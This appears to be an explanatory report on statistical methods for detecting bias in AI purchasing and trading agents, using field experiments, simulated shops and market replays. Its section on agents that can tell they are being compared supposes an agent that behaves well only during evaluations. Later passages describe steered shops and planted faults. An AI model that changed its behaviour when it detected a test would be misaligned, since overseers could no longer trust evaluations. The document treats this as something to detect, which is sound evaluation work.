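Holding out only one order in ten takes the least staff time, but it costs the most overall if the agent is biased, because the agent keeps overpaying on the other nine while the firm waits for a result. A firm with good reason to suspect bias should split its orders evenly between the agent and staff.

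Adjusting for luck makes the experiment faster. With a materials index that has a correlation of 0.8 with prices, an experiment that splits orders evenly needs about 2,540 of them, or just under three years. The adjustment is also safer with an experiment than without one, because if the firm misjudges the index's expected level or the odds of a strike, the error shifts both groups' averages equally and cancels out of the comparison.

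A firm could also try to save money by gradually sending more orders to whichever side is doing better. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of allocation in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*. It improved on a fixed split when different cases suited different options, but otherwise offered little benefit. It seems a poor way to find a 1% premium on every order, since early luck would often send orders to the wrong side.

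Few firms may be willing to withhold an AI system from a control group for long. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a randomized trial at the Chinese internet company Alibaba, in which some customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats. The trial covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats but lasted only 17 days. Alibaba gave the system to all its workers the next day, so there was no control group left for comparison if the system later got worse.

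### How much noise randomization leaves

The best evidence comes from advertising. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 randomized trials of online ads by large US retailers and financial firms, which spent a total of $2.8 million on them. Most trials reached millions of people. According to their 2013 working paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, the median campaign cost $75,000 and ran for 14 days. Lewis and Rao could link the ads each person saw to that person's purchases, both in shops and online.

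Even so, the results were extremely imprecise. The median 95% confidence interval for the return on investment was about 100 percentage points wide. A firm that estimated a 25% return could therefore not rule out a 25% loss or a 75% return.

Sales per person vary widely because most people buy nothing from a given retailer in a given fortnight, while a few spend a lot. The standard deviation was typically about ten times the average. In a representative campaign, the ads cost $0.14 per person, and average sales were $7 with a standard deviation of $75. If half of each sale is profit, a 25% return requires the ads to raise sales by $0.35 per person. The standard deviation is then 214 times that effect, compared with 15 times for the purchasing agent. Distinguishing this campaign from one that broke even would take an experiment with about 36 million people.

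Lewis and Rao also calculated what each trial could reliably detect. Ten of the 25 could detect whether the ads had any effect. Only three could distinguish a 50% return from a zero return, and none could distinguish a 10% return from zero. To do so, the median retail trial would have had to be 61 times larger, and the median trial at a financial firm 1,241 times larger. Predicting each person's sales from their past purchases removed up to 40% of the variance, but removing even half would narrow the confidence interval by only 29%.

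Without randomization, the estimates would have been far worse. Lewis and Rao give an example in which an ad pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the advertiser aims it at people already somewhat more likely to buy, the gap between viewers and non-viewers can be 600 times the ad's real effect. The trials removed that error but not the noise from people's erratic shopping.

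An experiment can detect much smaller effects if it measures something closer to the decision. Throughout 2016, AHL Partners, a hedge fund in London, randomly assigned orders for stock index futures to a human trader or an algorithm. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (Bojinov and Shephard, 2017) compared the trading costs of 2,271 of these orders from ten markets.

One method cost 1.11 basis points (hundredths of a percent) less than the other, or about $2,200 on a $20 million order. A difference that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. AHL did not tell the researchers which method was the algorithm. When each of the ten markets was analysed separately, the difference was statistically significant in only two, so a firm that traded in just one market would probably not have found a significant difference.

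AHL also left out its largest and smallest orders. Large decisions are hard to test because firms make so few of them. Suppose a firm tosses a coin to decide whether the agent or the buyer negotiates each of four big contracts. There are only 16 possible assignments, so even the most lopsided result would occur by chance 6% of the time. The firm would need at least five contracts to reach the usual 5% significance level, and far more to detect a small overpayment.

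### Price tests by customer, product or region

A seller can't charge the same customer two prices for the same purchase, so a pricing experiment has to divide customers, products or regions. Dividing customers gives the most observations, but customers who compare prices and find they paid more may complain or stop buying.

Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, randomized products rather than customers, partly to avoid charging customers different prices. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (Birr, Huelden and colleagues, 2026) reports 23 tests in 12 countries during sales events in 2023 and 2024. The tests covered 6.2 million products and lasted 4 to 10 days each. Half of the products got discounts from a new algorithm and the other half from the existing, partly manual process. The researchers compared how each half's results changed from before the test.

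| Measure | Effect of the new algorithm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | +6.00% | 0.79% to 11.03% |
| Revenue | +2.23% | −0.83% to 5.33% |
| Sales after returns | +0.56% | −3.10% to 4.26% |

This is good evidence that the algorithm raised profit during the sales, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. Detecting a 1% change in profit with 80% power would take roughly 50 times as much data. Zalando mainly wanted to check that the algorithm did no harm, but the tests couldn't rule out a 3% loss in sales after returns, so an algorithm that caused such a loss could have passed. The researchers also highlight a 16.7% profit gain in Germany, but that is one of the best results from many markets and probably overstates the true gain there.

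Tests by product can mislead when customers switch between products. Suppose a shop normally sells 1,000 shirts a week from each of two similar ranges. An agent discounts the first range, which then sells 1,100. Of the extra 100 sales, 40 come from people who would otherwise have bought from the second range, which sells 960. Comparing the two ranges gives a gain of 15% (1,100 against 960). But discounting both ranges would raise sales by only 6%, because neither would take customers from the other. Birr and colleagues tried to limit this problem by assigning similar products to the same group.

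Dividing by region avoids most switching, because few people travel to another city for a lower price, but there are far fewer regions than customers. Lewis and Rao describe a regional test of search ads at eBay, which they say was on the scale of tens of millions of dollars. The ads produced an estimated 0.44% of sales, with a 95% interval from −0.77% to 1.66%. The estimated average return was −68%, but the test couldn't rule out a profit of 16%.

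A firm with only a few regions can compare each tested market with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other markets that closely tracked it before the test. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) used this method to judge an AI pricing pilot. It set the weights using the nine weeks before the pilot, then compared revenue from week 10 onward. The pilot appeared to raise revenue, but a simple average of the control markets would have overstated the gain. Unlike randomization, this method can't rule out that something else changed in the tested markets in week 10.

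Rivals' reactions can distort a regional pricing test. Rivals may ignore price cuts in three cities but match them once the seller makes them nationwide, so the gain disappears after the test. Or a rival with a single national price may respond to the test by lowering that price, which reduces the seller's sales in tested and untested regions alike. A comparison between regions will miss that loss.

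Short tests also miss customers who leave later. Running them longer doesn't always help, because each extra week adds noise as well as information. Lewis and Rao show that adding a week weakens a test if that week's effect is less than half the average effect so far.

### Switching a whole market back and forth

Sometimes a company can't split its business into two groups without one affecting the other. If a ride-hailing company tries a new fare rule on half the drivers in a city, it also changes how much business the other half get. Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, explain that companies instead run a switchback experiment, in which they switch the whole city between the old and new rules at random times. Retailers do the same when a promotion on one product takes sales from others. The manufacturer could likewise give all of one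 week's orders to the agent and all of another's to the buyer, so they would not compete for the same stock.

The main difficulty is carryover, where one period's method affects the next period's results. Drivers who moved across town for a high fare are still there when the fare drops. Bojinov and colleagues say that the effects of surge pricing typically fade after an hour or two, so analysts can discard the first hours after each switch. This is harder to do for purchasing, because a six-month supply contract that an agent signs on Friday affects every week the buyer handles until the contract ends.

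The number of switches also limits the precision of a switchback experiment. In an example from *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026), a company tests a fare of $2.20 a mile against $2 over 20,000 ride requests. It draws a fare at random for each block of 1,000 requests, so it has only 20 independent assignments. Shorter blocks would give more assignments, but carryover from the previous block would distort a larger share of each block.

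In Liu and Zhong's method, the analyst can join neighboring blocks into longer stretches, and uses only the stretches where every block happened to get the same fare. If the company joins its 20 blocks into ten pairs, each pair has a 50% chance of being usable. A result can reach the 5% significance level only if at least five pairs are usable, so there is a 38% chance that the experiment can't reach that level no matter how large the effect is.

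A firm with several regions can get more assignments by switching each region separately. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) proposes choosing each period's assignments so that the two groups of regions have similar past results. This improves precision when past results help predict later ones.

### Running a second agent in parallel

A firm can also give every request to a second agent that chooses a supplier but doesn't buy anything. This puts no purchases at risk, and comparing the two agents' choices removes the effect of luck they share. For example, a strike that raises every supplier's quote raises the price of both agents' choices.

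Suppose the first agent's choices cost 1% more on average than the second's, and the difference on a single request has a standard deviation of 3%. The firm would then need about 71 requests to detect this difference with 80% power, compared with thousands for a holdout. However, this comparison uses quotes rather than final costs.

Parallel running, in which a second agent makes decisions that aren't carried out, works best for routine choices that don't affect one another. The second agent can't negotiate properly, since suppliers won't keep offering discounts to a buyer that never buys. If it decides to stock up in March, its later choices will assume stock the firm doesn't have. A parallel investment agent has an unearned advantage because its imaginary trades never move the market price. If both agents run on the same model, they may favor the same supplier because they share a bias,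 so their agreement would be weak evidence that the choice was good.

The firm can combine parallel running with a randomized experiment. Both agents choose a supplier for every order, and when they disagree, software picks one of the two choices at random. Orders on which they agree cost the same either way, so the comparison can leave them out without losing information. If the agents disagree on 20% of orders, a 1% average overpayment across all orders becomes a 5% difference on the disputed ones. The firm would need about 280 disagreements, or about 1,410 orders in total, which is a fifth of the number it would need if it split all orders evenly between the agents. The experiment also measures final costs, including those from late deliveries and returns.

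### When the agent can tell it is being compared

All these designs assume that the agent makes the same choices whether or not the firm is comparing it with something else. If the agent can recognize a comparison, it may behave well only during comparisons. Suppose it recognizes half of them and stops favoring Supplier A in those. The measured premium falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the firm needs four times as many orders to detect it. If the agent recognizes all of them, the measured premium is zero and more data won't reveal the favoritism.

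An agent could tell from many clues that it is part of a comparison. A second agent running in parallel may notice that it never gets an order confirmation. In a temporary holdout, the agent may see its workload fall by a tenth or find a message about the trial in its email. People react to comparisons too. A human buyer who knows about a holdout may bargain harder than usual, which could make a sound agent look biased.

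The best protection is to have the agent commit to a choice before the coin toss. In the combined design, for example, the agent chooses a supplier for every order without knowing whether the firm will carry out its choice. The software should also delay or disguise feedback that would let the agent work out which orders were part of the test. Making the experiment permanent removes another clue, because there is no ordinary period in which the agent can behave differently.

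Switching designs are more exposed, because an agent that learns the schedule can adjust before each change. It might rush orders from Supplier A just before the buyer takes over. Liu and Zhong developed a test for such anticipation, which checks whether results depend on future assignments. If the agent's purchases on Friday vary with the random draw for Monday, it has probably seen the schedule.

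A firm can also test directly whether the agent responds to signs of a comparison. It could add a note to a random half of requests saying that a buyer will review the choice. If the agent picks Supplier A for half of the ordinary requests but only a third of those with the note, about 136 requests of each kind would be enough to detect the difference with 80% power. At 900 orders a year, the test would take less than four months. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, since the agent may ignore the note but respond to some other clue, or act as if it is always being watched.

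## Tests of AI agents in simulated and replayed markets

Simulated and replayed markets avoid two problems with field experiments, which put real orders at risk and can take years to produce results. In a simulated shop, the designers set every product's price and features, so they know the best purchase before the agent starts. In a replayed market, the agent trades imaginary money through a stretch of real price history. Nobody knows the best trades in advance, and luck still affects the results.

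### Shops with a known best purchase

Li and colleagues designed each of the 52 tasks in their *CAVEAT* shopping tests to have one right answer among about 70 products. Each request sets hard requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and adds preferences, such as the lowest weight. Exactly one product meets every requirement and also comes first on every preference, so a program can mark a purchase right or wrong as soon as the agent places the order, without waiting for delivery or estimating a fair price.

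An agent might buy the wrong product only because the task is too hard, so the runs in neutral shops serve as a matched control. Agents bought the best product in 78.6% of those runs, so most of the tasks were within their ability. The rate fell to 17.3% in the steered shops, and that drop measures the effect of steering alone.

Roughly seven purchases in each version would be enough to detect a difference that large with 80% power, whereas detecting a fall of five percentage points would take about 1,140 in each. Suppose the manufacturer's agent overpays by 1% on average because it wrongly picks Supplier A on one order in five and pays 5% too much each time. If a sound agent makes the best purchase in 95% of test tasks and this one does so in 75%, about 46 tasks for each agent would be enough to tell them apart. The test on live prices needed 1,770 orders because strikes and warehouse sales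 also affected those prices.

Li and colleagues also scored how far each purchase fell short. If *x* is what the agent got on some preference, *R* is the level the request required and *B* is the best available, then

*s* = (*x* − *R*)/(*B* − *R*),

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The purchase scores the average of *s*² over all the preferences, or zero if it misses a hard requirement. For example, an agent with a budget of $1,000 that pays $900 when the best laptop costs $800 has an *s* of 0.5 and scores 0.25. The table also shows how often each model bought one of the six products that the steered shop promoted.

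| Model | Score, neutral shop | Score, steered shop | Bought a promoted product, neutral shop | Bought a promoted product, steered shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol (low effort) | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0% | 61% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1% | 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.73 | 0.11 | 4% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.11 | 1% | 53% |

GPT-5.6-Sol held up best, though its rate of best purchases still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Kimi-K2.6 did slightly better than Sol in the neutral shop but much worse in the steered one, so a test of ability alone would have wrongly ranked Kimi-K2.6 higher.

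The purchases of promoted products show that the errors tend to favor the seller. But a low rate of such purchases doesn't prove that an agent chooses well. In one of the nine shops, a smaller model, GPT-5.6-Luna, bought a promoted product in only 13% of steered runs, yet its average score was 0.01 because it rarely bought anything suitable. A firm that counted only purchases of promoted products would have rated Luna above Sol.

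These results come from eight steering devices working together. Li and colleagues also switched on one device at a time for GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort, with 60 purchases for each. Sol made the best purchase every time when all the devices were off. Sponsored slots alone reduced this to 63%, biased ranking to 75%, charges hidden until the product page to 83%, and preselected extras to 90%. With each of the other four devices, Sol missed the best purchase between one and four times. When the control has no misses, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if the agent misses at least six times in 60, so an agent that a device misleads one time in twenty could easily pass a test of this size.

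Catalog size also matters, and a firm that tests only with a short catalog can miss failures that appear with a longer one. At high effort, Sol made the best purchase in 90% of steered runs with the ordinary catalog. Li and colleagues then gave it catalogs of 2,112 products on 88 pages. It still found the best product in 90% of neutral runs, but in none of the 50 steered runs, where it always stopped on the first page.

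Some biases come from the wording of the request. In the large catalogs, Li and colleagues stated the same two preferences in both orders. When one preference came first, Sol bought the best product on that preference, among those it had looked at, in 45 of 50 runs. When the order was reversed, it favored the other preference in 41 of 50. If a factory's request form always lists delivery speed before price, a purchasing agent with this bias might overpay for speed on every order, even if no supplier has influenced it.

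Knowing the right answer helps little if the scoring ignores most of what the agent does. Fish and colleagues built a purchasing task in which agents running on 2024 models had 100 attempts at a purchase plan, and only the best attempt counted. That is a fair way to measure ability, but an agent that found the ideal plan once and favored Supplier A in the other 99 attempts would have gotten full marks.

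### Putting a price on a habit

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, measured shopping agents' habits without needing to know which product was the right choice. They showed three models pages of eight products, in two rows of four, and asked each model to pick one that would suit a typical person. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels. Because the positions were random, any extra sales in the top row must come from the position itself.

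Their model gives each product a utility *U*, and the chance that the agent picks product *j* is

exp(*Uⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*Uₖ*).

For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to *U*, and the price contributes −1.623 · ln(price). If a product moves to the top row, the seller can therefore multiply its price by exp(1.224/1.623), or about 2.1, without changing its chance of being chosen. The multiple is 1.9 for GPT-4.1 and 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger multiples are extrapolations, since the study varied prices only moderately.

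The top-row estimate for Claude Sonnet 4, based on 3,756 pages, has a standard error of 0.046, so the study could reliably detect only a preference worth at least 8% of the price.

A "Sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product, lowering a 10% chance of selection to between 8% and 9%. This fits with the *CAVEAT* results if sponsored products gain from their prominent position and not from the label. An "Overall Pick" label, which signals the shop's endorsement, raised a 10% chance to between 20% and 43%.

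Allouah and colleagues also ran tests with a right answer, in which the listings were identical except that one was cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheapest listing more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. Newer models did better, though GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly lower price about 9% of the time. On orders like these, such errors alone would make Claude Sonnet 3.5 overpay by about 0.6% on average. A firm looking for a 1% bias would have to allow for this, for example by checking whether the errors mostly benefit one supplier.

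These habits can change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top one, so a firm would need to repeat its tests after every model update. Telling agents to ignore position made little difference, and they still favored certain positions when they received a plain ranked list instead of a web page.

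### Replaying the stock market

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, built a replay of the US stock market called rta-bench-1. It covers the 2022 decline, the 2020 crash and rebound, and the rise from January to November 2026. An agent starts with $100,000, can hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies, and decides what to trade after every fifth market close. It sees prices, indicators and only headlines published by then. Its orders go through at the next morning's opening price, with realistic costs.

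Wang analyzed 91 runs of six models. The agent saw real companies and dates in "named" runs and disguised ones in "blind" runs. The table gives average returns in the blind runs.

| | 2026 rise | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
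| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

All six models seem to have done well in 2022, but on average they kept more than half their money in cash. To separate such effects from skill, Wang regressed each run's returns on four factors (the market, company size, growth and momentum), as investment firms do to subtract known luck. In the median run, these factors accounted for 78% of the return. No run had a statistically significant alpha, the return that the factors don't explain, and the largest *t*-statistic was 1.79 in absolute value. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

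That doesn't show that each agent was harmless or useless, because a single run gives only a very imprecise estimate of alpha. A run lasts about a year, and the median standard error of its alpha was 7.2% a year. Suppose a corrupted agent loses 2% a year. Its *t*-statistic would be about 0.28 in size after one year and, because it grows with the square root of time, would take about 52 years to reach 2. An 80% chance of detecting the loss would require a record of about 102 years.

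Combining the 91 runs helps less than combining 91 independent runs would, because they all come from the same three stretches of market history. The interval for the average alpha implies a standard error of about 1.2%. If every agent had lost 2% a year through the same fault, the combined test would have had only about a 37% chance of detecting the loss.

The models ranged from a small open one to mid-size commercial ones, so stronger models might well trade better. They would not necessarily be easier to judge, because the standard error depends mainly on how much the portfolio's value fluctuates.

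### How much one agent's runs differ

The same agent can earn very different returns on identical market history. When two runs of a model differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the disguised names, their returns differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna's six blind runs of 2026 returned between 1.5% and 16.1%. The best and worst models' average returns that year were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run per model would mostly reflect luck.

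Repeating a run with the same seed changed the result just as much, by 5.4 points on average. Wang had changed the code slightly between some of these runs, but much of the variation probably comes from the models, which don't always give the same answer to the same prompt.

A firm can average out this kind of luck by replaying the same period many times. A typical gap of 5.2 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. To detect a 2-point difference between two versions of an agent, the firm would need about 83 runs of each. That is feasible in software, but it would only show which version did better in that particular market. For example, a version could win in 2026 just because it held more shares, and would lose in 2022 for the same reason.

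In one of two experiments by Wang that resemble tampering, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash received headlines about the wrong companies. Across 18 pairs of runs, their returns were 2.2 points lower than with the right headlines. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 points lower to 1.1 points higher, so the returns didn't show whether the false information had done any harm.

In the other, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash whenever market conditions were uncertain or poor. The share of its money in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by 30.3 points on average. The effect on returns was again unclear, with an interval from −19.4 to +4.5 points. If someone secretly added such an instruction, a firm could notice quickly by tracking the agent's holdings, but might never find out if it tracked only profits.

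### Comparing each trade with a random one

Each run produces one yearly return but contains about 100 decisions on average. Wang scored all 9,101 decisions by how the chosen stock did against the S&P 500 fund over the next five trading days. The average score was −0.10%, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to 0.09%. The stocks that agents sold later beat the fund by 0.32%, so the agents tended to sell too early.

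Wang then replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and the choice to buy or sell. Wang repeated this 1,000 times to show what an agent with no ability to pick stocks would have earned on those days. The agents' decisions ranked, on average, at the 54th percentile of these random versions, and an agent with no skill would average the 50th. Seven runs ranked above the 95th percentile and six below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected in each group by chance.

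This comparison removes much of the luck that affects a whole sector on a given day, such as a bank failure that drags down every bank's shares. Scoring decisions can also detect smaller losses than estimating alpha can. With all the runs combined, Wang's data could reliably detect an average loss of about 0.28% per decision. If each decision moved 5% of the portfolio, 100 such decisions a year would lose 1.4% of the portfolio. With the combined alphas, the loss would have to reach about 3.4% a year to be detected as reliably.

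However, the random trades share the agent's timing and its choice of sector, so comparing against them can't reveal mistakes in either. In 2020 the agents held 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its low, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the rebound. Selling near the bottom was costly, but selling a random stock on the same day would have looked just as bad. A corrupted agent that bought too many bank shares could pass this comparison, as long as it chose typical banks.

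The agents' choices showed habits that could not be seen in their returns. For every decision, Wang recovered the exact prompt and tested which features made a purchase more likely. All five models that traded regularly had a statistically significant preference for stocks with positive news. Yet the news score had almost no relation to the following week's returns (a rank correlation of 0.004), and adding news factors to the regression barely improved its fit. A firm could use the same method to detect a preference for companies that paid for publicity, even if that preference had not yet cost it any money.

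### Planting faults to test the checker

A replay can make a bad agent look good if it leaks information from the future. Many tests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so an agent that trades at the 4 p.m. close can react to news published that evening. Wang tried a simple rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When headlines were matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade in 2026. When headlines were shown only after publication and trades were made at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade.

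rta-bench-1 checks for such leaks by replaying an agent's recorded answers on a copy of the market in which random data replace every price and headline after a certain date. Whatever the agent saw up to that date should stay the same. If any of it changes, later data must have leaked into it.

Wang tested this check by planting 48 leaks, inserting each of four kinds into four recorded runs from each of the three periods. Wang ran the check first on its standard dates, 30%, 55% and 80% of the way through each period, and then on the nearest days when the agent made decisions.

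| Planted leak | Caught in 2026, standard dates | Caught in 2020 and 2022, standard dates | Caught in all periods, decision days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines matched by calendar date | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Next day's return added to the prompt | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Headlines shown four hours early | 0 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Some headlines dated three days early | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 12 |

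With its standard dates, the check missed a quarter of the leaks, including a blatant one that revealed the next day's returns to the agent. The agents made decisions only every fifth trading day, and none of the three standard dates in 2026 fell on a decision day. A one-day leak affects only what the agent sees that day. Three randomly chosen dates would have had about a 51% chance (0.8³) of missing every decision day in a period.

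After the change of dates, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms in 24 replays of the unaltered software. The four runs in each group always gave the same result, so the evidence is closer to 12 successes out of 12, which would still be compatible with missing as many as 22% of such leaks.

The check also can't detect information the model already holds from its training. When GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without any data, how individual stocks had moved during parts of 2022, its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the true movements. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25. Wang found no sign that this memory improved the model's stock picking, but another model might benefit more from its own.

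A firm could test its controls by planting faults in a copy of its purchasing agent. For example, an engineer could make the copy favor Supplier A on one order in five, run it on last year's requests, and pass the results to the usual reviewers without telling them about the fault. If they miss it, their clean report on the real agent is weak evidence that the agent is unbiased. Planting faults of several sizes would show roughly how small a bias the reviewers can detect.

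### Live trading arenas

In a live arena, agents trade at current prices, usually with imaginary money. Future prices can't leak into the test because they don't exist yet. But each day happens only once, so researchers can't repeat a result or test a later model on the same days.

In *LiveTradeBench*, Yu, Li and You (2025) had 21 models trade for 50 trading days in 15 US stocks and on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. Stock returns ranged from 1.8% to 6.3%. GPT-4.1 did best on stocks but lost 34% on Polymarket. Across all the models, risk-adjusted performance in one market had almost no correlation with performance in the other. Yu and colleagues conclude that the two markets need different strategies, but luck alone in both markets would produce the same pattern.

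The gaps Wang measured between seeds give a rough idea of how much luck to expect. Scaled down to 50 days, they imply that 21 runs of one model would typically spread over about 8 points, more than the 4.5 points that separated the 21 different models on stocks. The comparison is approximate because the portfolios differed, but the stock results give little reason to think that some of these models trade better than others.

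Yu and colleagues also compared each agent with a delayed copy of itself, which held the portfolio the agent had chosen some days earlier. If the agent responds sensibly to new information, the delayed copy should earn less. Delays reduced returns by about 2% on Polymarket, but a two-day delay improved stock returns by 0.03%. Yu and colleagues take the results as evidence that the agents weren't guessing at random, which seems reasonable for Polymarket but not for stocks. A firm can easily run this test using past holdings and prices.

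In *When Agents Trade*, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) had AI agents make one trading decision a day for two months on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. They found that an agent's design affected its results more than the model it used, but two months and four assets are too little to be sure of this. With one design, returns on Tesla ranged from 10.6% to 40.8% across three of the models, all below the 46.9% return from simply holding the stock.

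### Scoring the process as well as the return

In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a live arena that also recorded how the agents worked. Five models traded 17 US stocks and six cryptocurrencies for about 30 days in April and May 2026, making decisions every four hours. In one version, the models had to follow a set of trading rules, including a limit on the share of the portfolio in a single asset. A program checked their decisions against the hard rules.

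| Model | Return | Hard-rule pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +5.77% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.74% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | +4.42% | 61% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | +3.50% | 89% |
| Grok-4.20 | +3.09% | 83% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 earned almost the same return, but GPT-5.4 broke the rules far more often. If decisions were independent, about 67 from each agent, or 11 days of trading, would be enough to detect this difference in rule-breaking. In practice it would take longer, because an agent that holds too much of one asset may still hold too much at its next decision, four hours later.

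Scores based on the process were also more stable. Depending on the version of the test, pairs of models swapped places between 19 and 29 times over the month in the return rankings, and between 0 and 8 times in the process rankings. But a stable score isn't necessarily useful. An AI judge gave some of the process scores, and an agent might reliably do well on a measure that has little to do with the firm's interests.

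The detailed records help explain why an agent broke a rule. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Max often exceeded the limit on a single asset because they miscalculated how much they would hold after a trade, an error that a calculator could help prevent. DeepSeek-V3.2 usually obeyed the rules, but many of its explanations contained little checking, and some relied on wrong figures for its own portfolio. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have underrated its decisions.

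### From a test market to a firm's own agent

A simulated shop can show how often an agent makes a certain mistake, but not how much the mistake costs a particular firm. Suppose an agent misses the best product in 40% of its purchases on sites that steer buyers, and each miss costs 10% of the purchase price. If 5% of the firm's spending goes through such sites, the firm loses 0.2% of its total spending. If all of it does, the firm loses 4%. The test measures only the 40% miss rate, so the firm has to work out the cost of each miss and the share of its spending on such sites from its own records.

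Real sellers also adapt to the agents they deal with. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a shopping platform and six sellers that learned by trial and error how to profit from a shopping agent's biases. The buyer's gain, measured as quality minus price, fell by 27% when only the platform could learn and by 37% when the sellers could too. However, the shopping agent was a formula, and Affonso set its biases partly from measurements by Allouah and colleagues. The result shows how a known bias could harm buyers more over time, but it isn't evidence about how any real agent behaves.

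An agent that behaves well only when it knows it is being tested could pass all of these tests. The instructions in rta-bench-1 tell the agent that it is managing a portfolio "in a historical simulation". This is fine for measuring skill, but it makes the benchmark poorly suited to detecting deliberate corruption. A firm could instead give its agent saved requests in exactly the same format as live ones.

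The firm should also test the agent with its real settings, memory and supplier lists, since the fault may lie there and not in the model. One simple design, based on matched controls, is to run each saved request twice, swapping the names of Supplier A and Supplier B between the two quotes. A sound agent should choose the better quote, whichever name is on it. If the corrupted agent picks Supplier A both times on 20% of requests and Supplier B both times on 2%, about 51 requests would be enough to detect the favoritism with 80% power.

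The firm could finish this test in an afternoon without placing an order. The test would miss any favoritism that depends on something outside the saved requests, such as a discount Supplier A offers the agent during a negotiation.

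## Records of buyers, fund managers and AI-run shops

Few AI agents have made decisions with real money for long. Records of human decisions are much larger, covering thousands of investment funds and millions of public purchases. Researchers have used these records to measure how much decision-makers differ, and the results suggest what a firm could learn from years of its own data.

### Fund managers compared with luck

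Among thousands of funds, some will beat the market for years by luck. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, worked out how well the luckiest should do. They used factor regression to estimate each US share fund's alpha from its returns between January 1984 and September 2006. They subtracted this estimate from the fund's returns, which kept the ups and downs but set the true alpha to zero. They then drew months at random to create 10,000 alternative histories in which no fund had skill. If the real results spread more widely than the simulated ones, some managers must be better or worse than others.

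The economist Cochrane explains in notes on the study that the variation in returns over time shows how far luck can spread the funds' averages, so any extra spread comes from skill. Suppose a firm has 100 purchasing agents with 900 orders each. Luck alone should give their average prices a standard deviation of 0.5%. If the actual figure is 0.7%, the agents' true averages have a standard deviation of √(0.7² − 0.5²), or about 0.5%. The firm knows that its agents differ, but not which ones are worse. Since luck accounts for about half the variance, an agent that seems to overpay by 1% probably overpays by about 0.5%.

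Fama and French found that few fund managers seemed good enough to cover their costs. Before fees, the best and worst funds had more extreme results than luck alone would produce. True alphas with a standard deviation of 1.25% a year fit the data well, and the simulations suggest a range of 0.75% to 1.75%. At 1.25%, about 16% of managers would have enough skill to beat their benchmark by more than 1.25% a year before fees.

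This ordinary variation in skill could hide a slightly corrupted agent. About 21% of managers would have a true alpha below −1% a year, so an agent whose alpha had fallen to −1% because of a fault would look like many mediocre managers, even to someone who knew its alpha exactly.

Nobody knows a fund's alpha exactly. If the unexplained part of its return varies by 5% a year, skill accounts for only about 6% of the variance in one year's results. Swedroe's *Sorting Luck From Skill* describes a similar result from Bradford Cornell's study of 1,034 funds, in which random noise explained about 92% of the differences in performance. Ten years of returns are better evidence. But if a fund beat its benchmark by 3% a year over ten years, the best estimate of its true alpha is still only about 1.2%, and there is a 12% chance that the manager has no skill.

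The simulations' results also depend on how researchers draw the months. In 2006, Robert Kosowski and three co-authors drew them separately for each fund and found that a substantial minority of managers were skilled. Fama and French drew the same months for every fund, because funds tend to do well or badly together. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2016) tried both methods on UK share funds. Before fees, 95% of managers failed to beat luck by Kosowski's method, and all of them failed by Fama and French's.

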